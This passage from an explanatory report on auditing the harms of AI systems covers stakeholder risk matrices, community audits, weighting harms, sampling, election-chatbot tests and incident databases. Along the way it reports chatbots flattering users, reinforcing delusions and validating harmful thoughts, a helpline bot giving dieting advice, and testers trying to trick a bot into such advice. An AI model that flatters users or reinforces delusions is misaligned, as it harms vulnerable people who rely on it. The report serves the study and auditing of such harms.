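1. The auditors fix the use and list the stakeholders. Tessa's use was to advise visitors to the website. The sketch has rows for visitors in general, visitors who have an eating disorder, the association, the company that built Tessa, and the psychologists and others who treat these patients. Visitors with an eating disorder get their own row because they have more to lose.
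2. The auditors ask each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, and the answers become the columns. ORCAA phrases the possible harms as statements beginning "It would be a problem if", which here might continue "a visitor with an eating disorder received dieting advice". The other concerns were whether Tessa's advice was helpful, whether people would go on trusting the association, and whether Tessa saved money.
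3. The auditors colour each cell according to how likely the harm is, how many people would suffer it and how badly. Red means that the group could suffer grave harm or that the system breaks a hard constraint such as a law. Yellow marks a lesser worry and green marks none. The sketch has two red cells, one for harmful advice to visitors with eating disorders and one for the association's loss of public trust.
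4. The auditors devise a test for each serious concern and decide what should happen if the system fails it. The firm's slides, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), include this step in the matrix itself. Testers could try to trick Tessa into giving dieting advice, and the association could regularly put questions to it that have known correct answers. Tessa would have to meet set targets to stay in service.

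O'Neil compares the result to an aeroplane's cockpit, in which each serious concern has a dial and each dial has a red line.

The matrix makes people discuss who could get hurt before they discuss accuracy, and it needs no access to the model. But the result depends heavily on who draws up the rows. The Tessa sketch is a thought experiment done without interviewing stakeholders, and it has no row for the five employees who lost their jobs or for the families of people with eating disorders. It also doesn't separate out callers in crisis, who were a growing share of helpline users and may have needed to talk to a person. The article says that stakeholders are not always obvious at the start and that auditors should keep revising the matrix.

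The colours can also mislead. In the sketch, a patient's relapse and a non-profit's damaged reputation are both red, so a reader who counts red cells would treat them as equal. There is an argument for marking the reputational damage red, since people who stop trusting the non-profit may look for advice somewhere worse.

### What a community audit found

A group's own members may think of concerns that hired auditors would not. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) adds that the market for expert audits may give auditors a reason not to challenge the status quo. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) report an audit by 16 queer people at a 90-minute workshop run by the organisation Queer in AI at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Participants split into four groups, each of which spent 30 minutes using a worksheet to analyse one kind of system.

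The worksheet divided harms into four types, which researchers first developed to classify the risks children face online. Content harms come from what a system produces or removes, and conduct harms come from the behaviour it makes possible. Contact harms concern the connections it creates or cuts off, and contract harms come from the terms on which people use it or work on it. For each type, the groups looked for origins at five stages, from choosing the problem to the final evaluation.

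One group examined a therapy chatbot for queer young people, trained on transcripts of real therapy. Participants worried that the transcripts would carry over old clinical attitudes that treated queerness as an illness, and that a chatbot built to please would validate harmful thoughts that a therapist would challenge. They also said the chatbot may do more good than harm for a young person who has no accepting therapist nearby, or for whom seeing one would be dangerous.

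The group considering a free, ad-funded chatbot imagined a user who mentions a gambling problem and then sees casino adverts, and a queer user whom advertisers steer towards "conversion therapy". Users would be unable to tell whether a recommendation served them or the advertiser.

The content moderation group looked at a filter that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. Its members thought the most important decision was what to count as explicit, which someone chose before the model was trained. If that definition treats queer bodies as inherently sexual, drag performers and transgender creators have posts removed, and some lose their livelihoods while others learn to censor themselves.

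Affected parties include the workers who label hateful material to train content filters. A queer worker may spend the day reading hatred of people like herself. If she lives in a country that criminalises homosexuality, she can't explain her distress to an employer or a court without risking prosecution.

Tests of outputs could have caught some of these harms. An auditor who thought to mention gambling to the chatbot would see the casino adverts, and one with enough images could compare how often the filter removes images posted by different groups. But outputs don't show which posts performers decided not to upload, that a teenager never sought therapy, or what a labeller is paid. All four groups traced harms to the choice of problem and the collection of data, which a test of the finished system does not examine.

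That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every group used the same worksheet, which asked about those stages. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were few, came from one conference and had technical backgrounds in AI, so they may not have noticed what other queer people would. The researchers did not run a conventional technical audit of the same systems, so they cannot show that the workshop found anything such an audit would have missed. The groups examined types of system rather than actual products, so they identified hazards rather than actual harms. The workshop is best treated as a way to decide what an audit should look for.

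*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes one way to connect such judgements to a real system, by pairing logs of people's conversations with a community's own account of which ones succeeded or failed. This still relies on people noticing that something went wrong, so a community audit would also miss the job applicant who never heard of her ranking. Cha points out that audits by users mostly find harms that people can report as bad experiences, so they too can miss the gradual harms of a personalised chatbot.

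### What makes one harm worse than another

After identifying the affected parties, auditors usually have a list of harms that are hard to compare. Under the United Nations guide, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people suffer it, and how fully they can be restored to their previous situation. Any one of these alone can make a harm severe.

A harm's weight also depends on how long it lasts. A single wrongful deduction of $50 is an annoyance, but the same deduction every month for two years costs $1,200. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) treats financial harm as less lasting than other kinds, because compensation, a job or aid can usually make up for it, but warns that exclusion can prolong it. For example, a false debt may stop someone from renting a flat long after the agency cancels the debt.

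Prior disadvantage makes the same loss worse, so auditors can weight each loss in inverse proportion to income. If the reference income is $50,000 a year, a $50 loss to someone who earns $10,000 counts as 50 × 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = $250. Income is only a rough guide to disadvantage, since a person with an ordinary income may have nobody to turn to because of illness or a lack of family. According to the United Nations guide, vulnerability depends on context, so auditors should not assume that a given group is vulnerable everywhere.

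These considerations can conflict. Suppose system A wrongly takes $50 from each of 10,000 people, while system B wrongly takes $20,000 from each of 20 people, who all lose their homes as a result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 20 |
| Money lost per person harmed | $50 | $20,000 |
| Total money lost | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Homes lost | 0 | 20 |

A caused $100,000 more in total losses than B, but B's loss per person harmed was 400 times as large. Averaging the losses over everyone the systems judged would nearly hide the harm. If each had judged a million people, the average loss would be 50 cents for A and 40 cents for B.

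The total doesn't include the loss of the homes. If auditors value each lost home at more than $5,000 beyond the $20,000, B is also worse on total loss, because 20 × $5,000 makes up the $100,000 difference. Few people would value a home at less than that. But suppose that A's victims earn $10,000 a year and B's earn $50,000. With the income weights, A's total rises to $2.5 million while B's stays at $400,000. Each home would then have to count for more than $105,000 to make B worse, so the ranking depends on the weights the auditors choose.

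### The case for a single index

An agency that can afford to repair only one system this year has to rank them. If nobody writes down how much a lost home counts compared with a $50 deduction, the officials who choose will still apply some weight, but nobody else will be able to challenge it. A single index makes the weights public and applies them the same way to every system.

Money is the most common unit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives a six-level scale that starts from deaths and converts them into equivalent damages and job losses. It puts a bad multi-car crash at the same level as a $20 million theft, and a plane crash at the same level as a $500 million scam. The upper limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, which gives 21, 714 and 39,270 deaths before rounding. Such a scale may help with planning for catastrophes, but it is far too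 coarse for A and B, which would both be at the lowest level.

Years of healthy life lost, a measure from public health, can put illness and death on one scale without giving them a monetary value. A year spent in a condition with a weight of 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a healthy year lost. Suppose system A causes 10,000 people a week of worry each, at a weight of 0.02, and system B causes 20 people a year of depression each, at a weight of 0.4. A causes a loss of 10,000 × 1/52 × 0.02, or about 3.8 healthy years, and B causes a loss of 20 × 0.4 = 8. Raising the weight for worry to 0.05 brings A's total to about 9.6 and reverses the ranking. A small change in the weight of a mild harm can have this effect when the harm reaches thousands of people.

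Canada already uses an index to regulate its own departments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about the risks of an automated system, worth up to 169 points in total. The score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels, including for human involvement in decisions. The tool rates planned systems rather than harm already done, but it shows how a single score can hide the weight given to different concerns. Questions about the system's impact, including effects on people's rights, health and finances, are worth at most 52 points, while questions about its data are worth up to 55. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer.

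### The case for separate figures and thresholds

The main objection to an index is that gains or small losses for some people can offset severe harm to others. The United Nations guide says that, for human rights, a benefit in one area cannot make up for a failure in another. For example, an agency that saves 10,000 claimants an hour of paperwork each still has an obligation to a family it made homeless.

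Another objection is that severity scores should not be added up at all. Many harm databases rate severity in ordered categories such as minor, moderate and severe. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, explain that such categories allow ranking without any assumption about the distances between them. Adding scores requires those distances. If minor is 1 and severe is 3, four minor harms outweigh one severe harm, but if severe is 10 they don't, and the categories give no reason to prefer either number.

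Giudici and colleagues studied 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates each incident on ten kinds of harm. They adapted the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to show how concentrated the ratings are. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. The ordinary Gini index can also measure how concentrated financial losses are. If one agency ran both A and B, 20 of the 10,020 people harmed, or 0.2%, would bear 44% of the financial loss, which gives an index of about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the index doesn't measure severity, so it would be 0 if every person harmed lost the same amount and a home.

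A scale can keep different kinds of harm in separate columns and still relate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses five levels, the third of which covers 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or major rights violations affecting thousands of people. Placing these harms on the same level implies a rough exchange rate between them, though an index would need a more precise one. The bands are also wide, so one casualty gets the same rating as 99. Both A and B would fall below this level on financial loss, and anyone who looked only at that column would miss the evictions.

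*AI Harmonics* (2025) assigns severity to groups of stakeholders and combines it with how often each group is harmed. This looks like a poor substitute for rating the injuries themselves, because within one category of harm, a late payment to a benefit claimant would count the same as a claimant losing their home.

For most harm audits, it seems better to report deaths, lost homes, wrongful refusals and financial losses separately, and to set a threshold for each before the results are in. An index combining these harms can then help decide which repair comes first, if the auditors publish its weights and show which changes to them would alter the ranking. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows why the measures have to be chosen early, since people may tolerate different risks depending on whether they count lives lost or quality of life.

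Deployers can get around thresholds by staying just under them. A rule that triggers action when anyone loses more than $1,000 would apply to B but not to A, however many people A charged. The agency therefore also needs a threshold for the number of people harmed, and probably one for the total harm. If the limits were one lost home and 1,000 people harmed, the agency would have to respond to both systems, to B because of the evictions and to A because of the number of people it charged.

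## Collecting evidence from a system in use

A threshold of one lost home works only if someone finds out when a family loses its home. Auditors can read the system's decision logs, submit pairs of test cases, run scripted accounts, collect records from users, go through complaint and appeal files, or interview people. Every method misses some harms, and a deployer that dislikes the findings will probably use those gaps to attack the audit.

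### Decision logs

A decision log is a system's record of the cases it handled. For a welfare agency's fraud detector, it would contain the data on each claimant, the score, whether the detector flagged the case, and what the caseworker did next. Auditors draw a random sample of entries and have qualified people decide the cases again without seeing the score. This gives them an error rate for real decisions and the names of people the agency treated wrongly.

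Reviewers in the Kenyan clinic trial did something similar when they rated the language model's high-severity alerts. A harm audit would start with the 82 alerts they did not rate as safe and appropriate.

A log can't reveal a mistake that was already in the data. Suppose the agency confuses a claimant with a better-paid man of the same name. The log shows the wrong salary, so a reviewer who works only from the log will also conclude that the claimant earns too much. Auditors therefore need to contact some of the sampled claimants and check the facts with them. The log also ends with the decision, so it won't show whether a family later lost its home, and it has no entry for people whom the detector deterred from applying.

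Auditors who depend on a company for its logs may get only one chance to request them. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes a study of chatbots before three German state elections in 2024. Microsoft gave the researchers usage data for its chatbot, Copilot. In the four days around each vote, the data showed a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections. The researchers couldn't tell whether people wanted help with their vote or just the results, and they had little opportunity to ask Microsoft for more data.

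### Paired tests

In a paired test, auditors submit two cases that differ in a single attribute, such as a name, a dialect or a language. If the results differ consistently, the attribute is the cause, because nothing else changed.

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked six leading models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, in both English and Spanish. They compared the replies with answers compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of replies were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. The share of outdated or inaccurate replies was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. Each model answered each question only once in each language, so the difference within any one pair could be chance, but chance is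 unlikely to explain a 16-point gap across 900 pairs.

The researchers also checked whether their analysts had marked English and Spanish replies differently. They had analysts compare the replies side by side for 25 questions with especially large gaps.

A paired test measures only the difference between groups, so a detector that wrongly stopped a tenth of payments to every group would pass. The test can also miss discrimination that works through a detail the auditors left unchanged. If they change a claimant's ethnicity but keep her postcode, and the detector relies on postcodes that closely track ethnicity, the two scores will match. Outsiders can't easily run a paired test on a benefits agency, since applying under an invented name could be fraud. The agency could instead change one field in old files and run them through a copy of the detector, though that wouldn't show what caseworkers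 do with the score.

### Scripted test accounts

An auditor can use a scripted account to pose as a user and keep every reply. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used such accounts in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* to test whether ChatGPT encourages delusions. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania or psychosis, and home-made scientific theories. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants scored each of ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help.

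The researchers ran the 14 conversations on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the ordinary chat product and the developer interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send text to a model. In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, after weighting by strength. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely disagreed. Conversations with almost the same overall score could develop very differently from turn to turn, which a single question would not have revealed. This matters for any test of a chatbot, even though both models are now old.

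Auditors can use a scripted account to find hazards but not actual injuries, because the user is invented. The script is also a guess about how people in distress write. In the British medical experiment, simulated patients did better than real ones, so results from scripted users may be too favourable.

### Evidence from the people affected

Users can donate their chat histories, letters or screenshots. Diakopoulos considers donated records of what people saw in online feeds more faithful to real use than simulations. A donated chat history also reflects the information the chatbot had accumulated about its user, which a new account lacks. But donors are self-selected. If a chatbot harmed 50 of the 500 people who answer an appeal for bad experiences, that doesn't show that it harmed 10% of its users. Studies of harmed users' chat logs, which matter most for psychological injury, have the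 same weakness. It is better for auditors to pick users at random, ask them for their records and publish the number who refused.

Complaint and appeal files contain the claimant's objection, the agency's reply and sometimes an official finding that the decision was wrong. They are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. For example, 40 appeals might all mention the same out-of-date rent figure. The files omit everyone who never learned of the system, gave up or was too late to appeal. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and every one of those appeals succeeds, 30 successful appeals imply 300 wrongful refusals. An agency can also keep cases out of the file by quietly paying people before anyone rules on their appeals.

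Interviews are the best way to learn what happened after a decision, such as whether a family borrowed money, missed its rent or stopped dealing with the agency. Staff can describe habits that don't appear in any log, like approving every flag on Friday afternoon to clear the backlog. But people forget dates and amounts, and a claimant usually can't know whether the detector or a clerk stopped her payment. Auditors should check what she tells them against her bank statements and the decision log.

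The methods work well in sequence. Auditors can use complaints and interviews to decide what to look for, count the cases in the log, and then run a paired test to check whether one attribute changed the outcome.

### How many cases it takes to find a rare harm

An auditor who checks 1,000 decisions and finds no harm may be tempted to report that there is none. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that one random case shows no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

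1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an audit finds no harm in a sample of 1,000 cases, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A harm that occurs in 0.15% of cases has about a 22% chance (0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in the sample. In a system that makes a million decisions a year, that harm would affect 1,500 people annually.

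| Random cases checked | Upper bound if none shows harm | Chance of missing a harm with a true rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 86% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | under 0.1% |

Auditors can often learn more from a small sample by drawing it from the decisions where the harm is concentrated. Suppose an agency made 100,000 decisions, stopped payments in 5,000 of them, and was wrong to do so in 150. Those 150 are 0.15% of all decisions but 3% of the stoppages. A random sample of 100 stoppages would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them, the same as a random sample of 2,000 from the whole log. However, sampling only stoppages would not find people whom the agency paid too little.

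The formula is valid only when reviewers recognise every harm they see. If they recognise half, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, and the chance that they find no harm in 1,000 cases rises from 22% to 47%.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. Kirgis and colleagues scored 1,120 replies, but these came from only 56 conversations, 14 for each combination of model and interface. A harm that was absent from all 14 could still occur in up to 19% of such conversations. That figure also assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose their conversations to be difficult.

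### The dispute over chatbots' election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including chatbots and Google's AI search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers across 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google autocomplete searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained a wrong or outdated fact, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

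In November 2026, NPR reported the companies' responses in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

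Meta made a similar objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had reported that most of its testers judged about half of the models' answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reports Meta's reply that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would use a different product, Meta AI.

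Companies are right, at least sometimes, that a system behaves differently through the developer interface than in the product people use. In the German study, Google's Gemini gave inaccurate answers 45% to 60% of the time through the developer interface, but the browser chatbot blocked almost all questions about the elections. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the developer interface.

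A model can perform worse in its chat product than through the developer interface. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both channels to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within seconds of each other and five times each. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was on a test of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would side with whoever was telling the story, which it did more often in the chat product. Adding the publicly known parts of the products' hidden instructions barely reduced the average gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that both channels ran exactly the same model.

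On general questions, then, testing a chatbot through the developer interface is more likely to overstate its performance than to understate it. Voting questions may be an exception because some companies add special safeguards for them, so the average result alone isn't enough to dismiss Anthropic's objection. Repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison with voting questions would largely settle the matter. Failing that, the non-profit could publish Claude's error rate separately for each channel.

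Testers use the developer interface because it lets them ask many questions quickly and without manual work. Fortune (2025) describes a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day before the 2024 presidential election and collected more than 16 million replies. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours in the chat products. At that pace, asking 12,000 questions once would take ten days. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy and paste messages by hand. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of the six models in their election test, and they warn that voters may see different replies in the apps.

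Results from the developer interface still matter, because other companies build products on it and their customers may receive those answers without the safeguards. But they aren't evidence of what people using the chatbot itself see. The same caution applies outside elections. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that ChatGPT mostly displayed editorial and review sources in its chat product but shifted towards manufacturer and brand sources through the developer interface. Anyone who tested only the developer interface would have overestimated how much chatbot users saw from manufacturers and brands.

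The standard used to judge replies can change an error rate as much as the channel used to collect them. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 29% of English replies as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but judged that only 12% were likely to seriously mislead a voter. States United, an American organisation that also tested election answers in 2026, described technically accurate replies as a key improvement but criticised them for not directing voters to official sources.

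### Auditing individual interactions

Even a perfect test of the chat product would use accounts that do not belong to real users. Cha argues that audits of personalised chatbots should examine individual interactions between a system and its real users, and says existing audits make three assumptions.

1. Auditors can specify harms away from real use. They typically send prompts to a system that has no memory of the user, although months of conversation may be what makes a reply harmful.
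2. Members of a group experience harm in the same way. Cha cites a study in which a GPT model was likelier to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to people with names associated with women. Some would find this insulting and others would be glad of the suggestion.
3. Harm stays the same over time. A user may at first enjoy recommendations for food from her own culture and later come to see them as stereotyping.

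Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and explain why if they wish. To avoid writing every explanation themselves, they could adopt, edit or reject descriptions by people with similar experiences. The marks would influence later replies but would not settle what is harmful. The proposal covers only harms that users can notice and report, and it excludes slurs and explicit stereotypes, on which people broadly agree.

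Cha argues that having the chatbot learn each user's sensitivities on its own would put the most work on people whose views differ most from the system's defaults. They would see more harmful replies before the chatbot adapted and would have to reveal more about themselves to correct it.

The case against memoryless tests is convincing, but the proposal would take auditors a lot of time. Reading 1,000 conversations of 50 exchanges each, at two minutes per exchange, would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months for one full-time reader. If the auditors found no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations would still be 0.3%. Collecting marks from users would take auditors much less time, but only because the users would do the work, and Cha acknowledges that this burden could again fall mainly on marginalised people.

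Privacy is a harder problem. To judge a reply in context, an auditor may need to read what the user told the chatbot about her health, her debts or her sister, who never agreed to share this information. Making participation voluntary protects people, but those with the most reason to distrust the company will probably decline, and the audit will then miss the harm done to them. Auditors could ask for only the marked exchange and a few messages before it, but they might then miss the earlier messages that made it harmful.

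The biggest problem is comparing results. If one chatbot collects twice as many marks as another, its replies may be worse, or its users may be quicker to object. A rise after an update is just as hard to interpret. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes MIT researchers who study the election answers AI gives different people. They said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still developing rigorous ways to analyse the data. Cha also concedes that disagreement and change over time "resist clean measurement".

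Marks from users therefore look more useful for discovering harms than for setting a harm rate. Auditors could turn the common complaints into scripted conversations, give test accounts several standard histories, and run the same conversations on every chatbot. This would miss harms that depend on one person's history, but it would allow comparisons between chatbots. Auditing the fraud detector requires none of this, because a family that wrongly loses its payments is worse off however it interprets the decision.

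### What deployers can change and what testers risk

A deployer can alter a system while auditors are still studying it. Kirgis and colleagues twice tested a developer interface that OpenAI had provided specifically for evaluating how its chat product behaved. The tests were two months apart, and the interface's behaviour reversed between them. Chatbot replies also vanish, so nobody can find out later how a system would have answered a question that it wasn't asked at the time.

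Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend asking an AI system the same questions every day or week and keeping the replies. Their own project, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion, and a week later its refusals were back to normal. An audit confined to that week would have been misleading. The records can't show whether OpenAI made the change deliberately.

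Some changes to a system result from the audit itself. The researchers in the German study told companies what they had found around the first two state elections, then tested again before the third. Copilot blocked about 35% of election questions in August and about 80% in the later test. The other companies made no changes that the researchers could detect. Microsoft's response was probably good for voters, though the safeguard still blocked as few as 2% of prompts on some topics involving parties and candidates. Auditors who want to measure past harm should finish collecting evidence before they share any findings, then test again to see whether the repair worked.

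A company that recognises a tester could also treat that account differently. Wang and colleagues note that platforms may send different accounts to different versions of a model without saying so. The researchers rotated their tests among several new accounts with the same settings and opened a fresh browser profile for each round. A deployer has more control over evidence from decision logs, because it chooses which records to keep and may choose which to hand over. Auditors should draw the sample themselves and check the logs' totals against an outside figure, such as the number of payments an agency's bank made.

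Companies can also make testing difficult or legally risky. Technical restrictions stopped the German researchers from automating their questions to the Gemini and ChatGPT chatbots, so they used the developer interfaces instead. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms' terms of service may forbid automated browsing even for research, and that anyone repeating their work could face legal obstacles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. A federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the main American anti-hacking law. That ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it doesn't stop a company from closing a tester's accounts or suing for breach of contract. Testers can reduce the risk by asking questions slowly, avoiding other people's data and getting legal advice first, but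 they will still depend on the company tolerating their tests unless they have a legal right to the data.

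## Turning incident reports into rates of harm

Auditors who get no help from a company can still use other people's reports about its system. Journalists, lawyers and volunteers have documented thousands of cases in which AI allegedly hurt someone, and public databases collect them. These databases provide only a count of harms, so auditors who want a rate must also estimate how much people used the system.

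### The main collections

Contributors send news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Just 123 named people had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%), so the database depends heavily on what a small group happens to read.

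*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They also include some near misses. In one, which the OECD would call a hazard, a bank employee stopped a customer from sending money to a scammer who had cloned a relative's voice.

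The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) also takes submissions from the public and has volunteer editors. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it among the main databases.

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry, so a death can be counted twice if a lawsuit over it is filed a year later.

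Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the OECD monitor, over six times as many as in the AI Incident Database, but many were duplicates or general stories about a trend. When they searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed the duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

### Which harms reach a database

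A harm has to pass six filters to enter a database. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database's sources must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 90% of cases pass each filter, 53% reach the database, but fewer than 2% do if only half pass each one.

Dramatic harms reported in English are the most likely to be recorded as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

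How people search for incidents adds to the problem. According to the AI Incident Database, some of its early entries came from the first three pages of Google results for chosen keywords. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented, while harms that occur through routine administration may be underrepresented. Wrongful benefit stoppages are one such harm, so an auditor who finds no entries about a welfare agency's fraud detector has learned very little about its safety.

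### Why a raw count can mislead

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

Exposure is the number of decisions, people or conversations that the harm could have affected. Suppose that in one year the agency triples its use of the fraud detector and makes it more accurate, while a newspaper investigation makes claimants more likely to report mistakes.

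| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (exposure) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Wrongful stoppages | 300 | 600 |
| Share reported | 2% | 4% |
| Reports | 6 | 24 |

Reports quadrupled and wrongful stoppages doubled, but the risk of a wrongful stoppage in each decision fell by a third. Someone who saw only the reports would think the detector had become much more dangerous.

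Even when victims know they have lost money, very few may report it. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on American surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, there is one complaint for about every 21 victims. If the share rose to 6%, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

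Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies 500 travellers, editors could create one entry or 500, but they rarely have time to create 500.

### A method for separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method, partly borrowed from epidemiology, for finding out whether a harm is becoming more common per use. The analyst begins with a question that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For the fraud detector, the analyst might ask, "Among benefit claimants whom the detector scores, how many wrongly lose a payment per year?"

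The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available for each.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies file with a regulator |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | A survey's rate of exposure to scams multiplied by a census population |
| 3 | Experts' judgement of a plausible range | A panel's upper and lower limits |
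| 4 | No estimate | A range wider than a hundredfold, or experts who cannot agree |

Incident databases give a minimum count of harms, since at least the recorded cases should have happened. Turning that count into a rate also requires an estimate of how often the system was used, and confidence in the rate depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Researchers tried to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition but gave up, because only a few cases were documented each year and nobody had counted how often state and local police ran searches.

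Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate in each period. The direction of the rate and the direction of exposure together determine the trajectory:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

If the analyst can't establish either direction with enough confidence, the result is "unclassifiable". The labels describe change but not scale, so "mitigating" can apply to a harm that injures more people every year.

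### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main case concerns Americans who turn to chatbots for support when thinking about suicide or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 included a reply that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

The AI Incident Database was of little use for estimating rates of harm. A language model that searched it counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

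OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this amounts to 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap. These figures count people in distress, whatever the cause, so they measure exposure rather than harm.

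These estimates are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose 150 in every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detection system finds them all but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 250 people, of whom about 100, or 40%, show no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially.

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate as follows:

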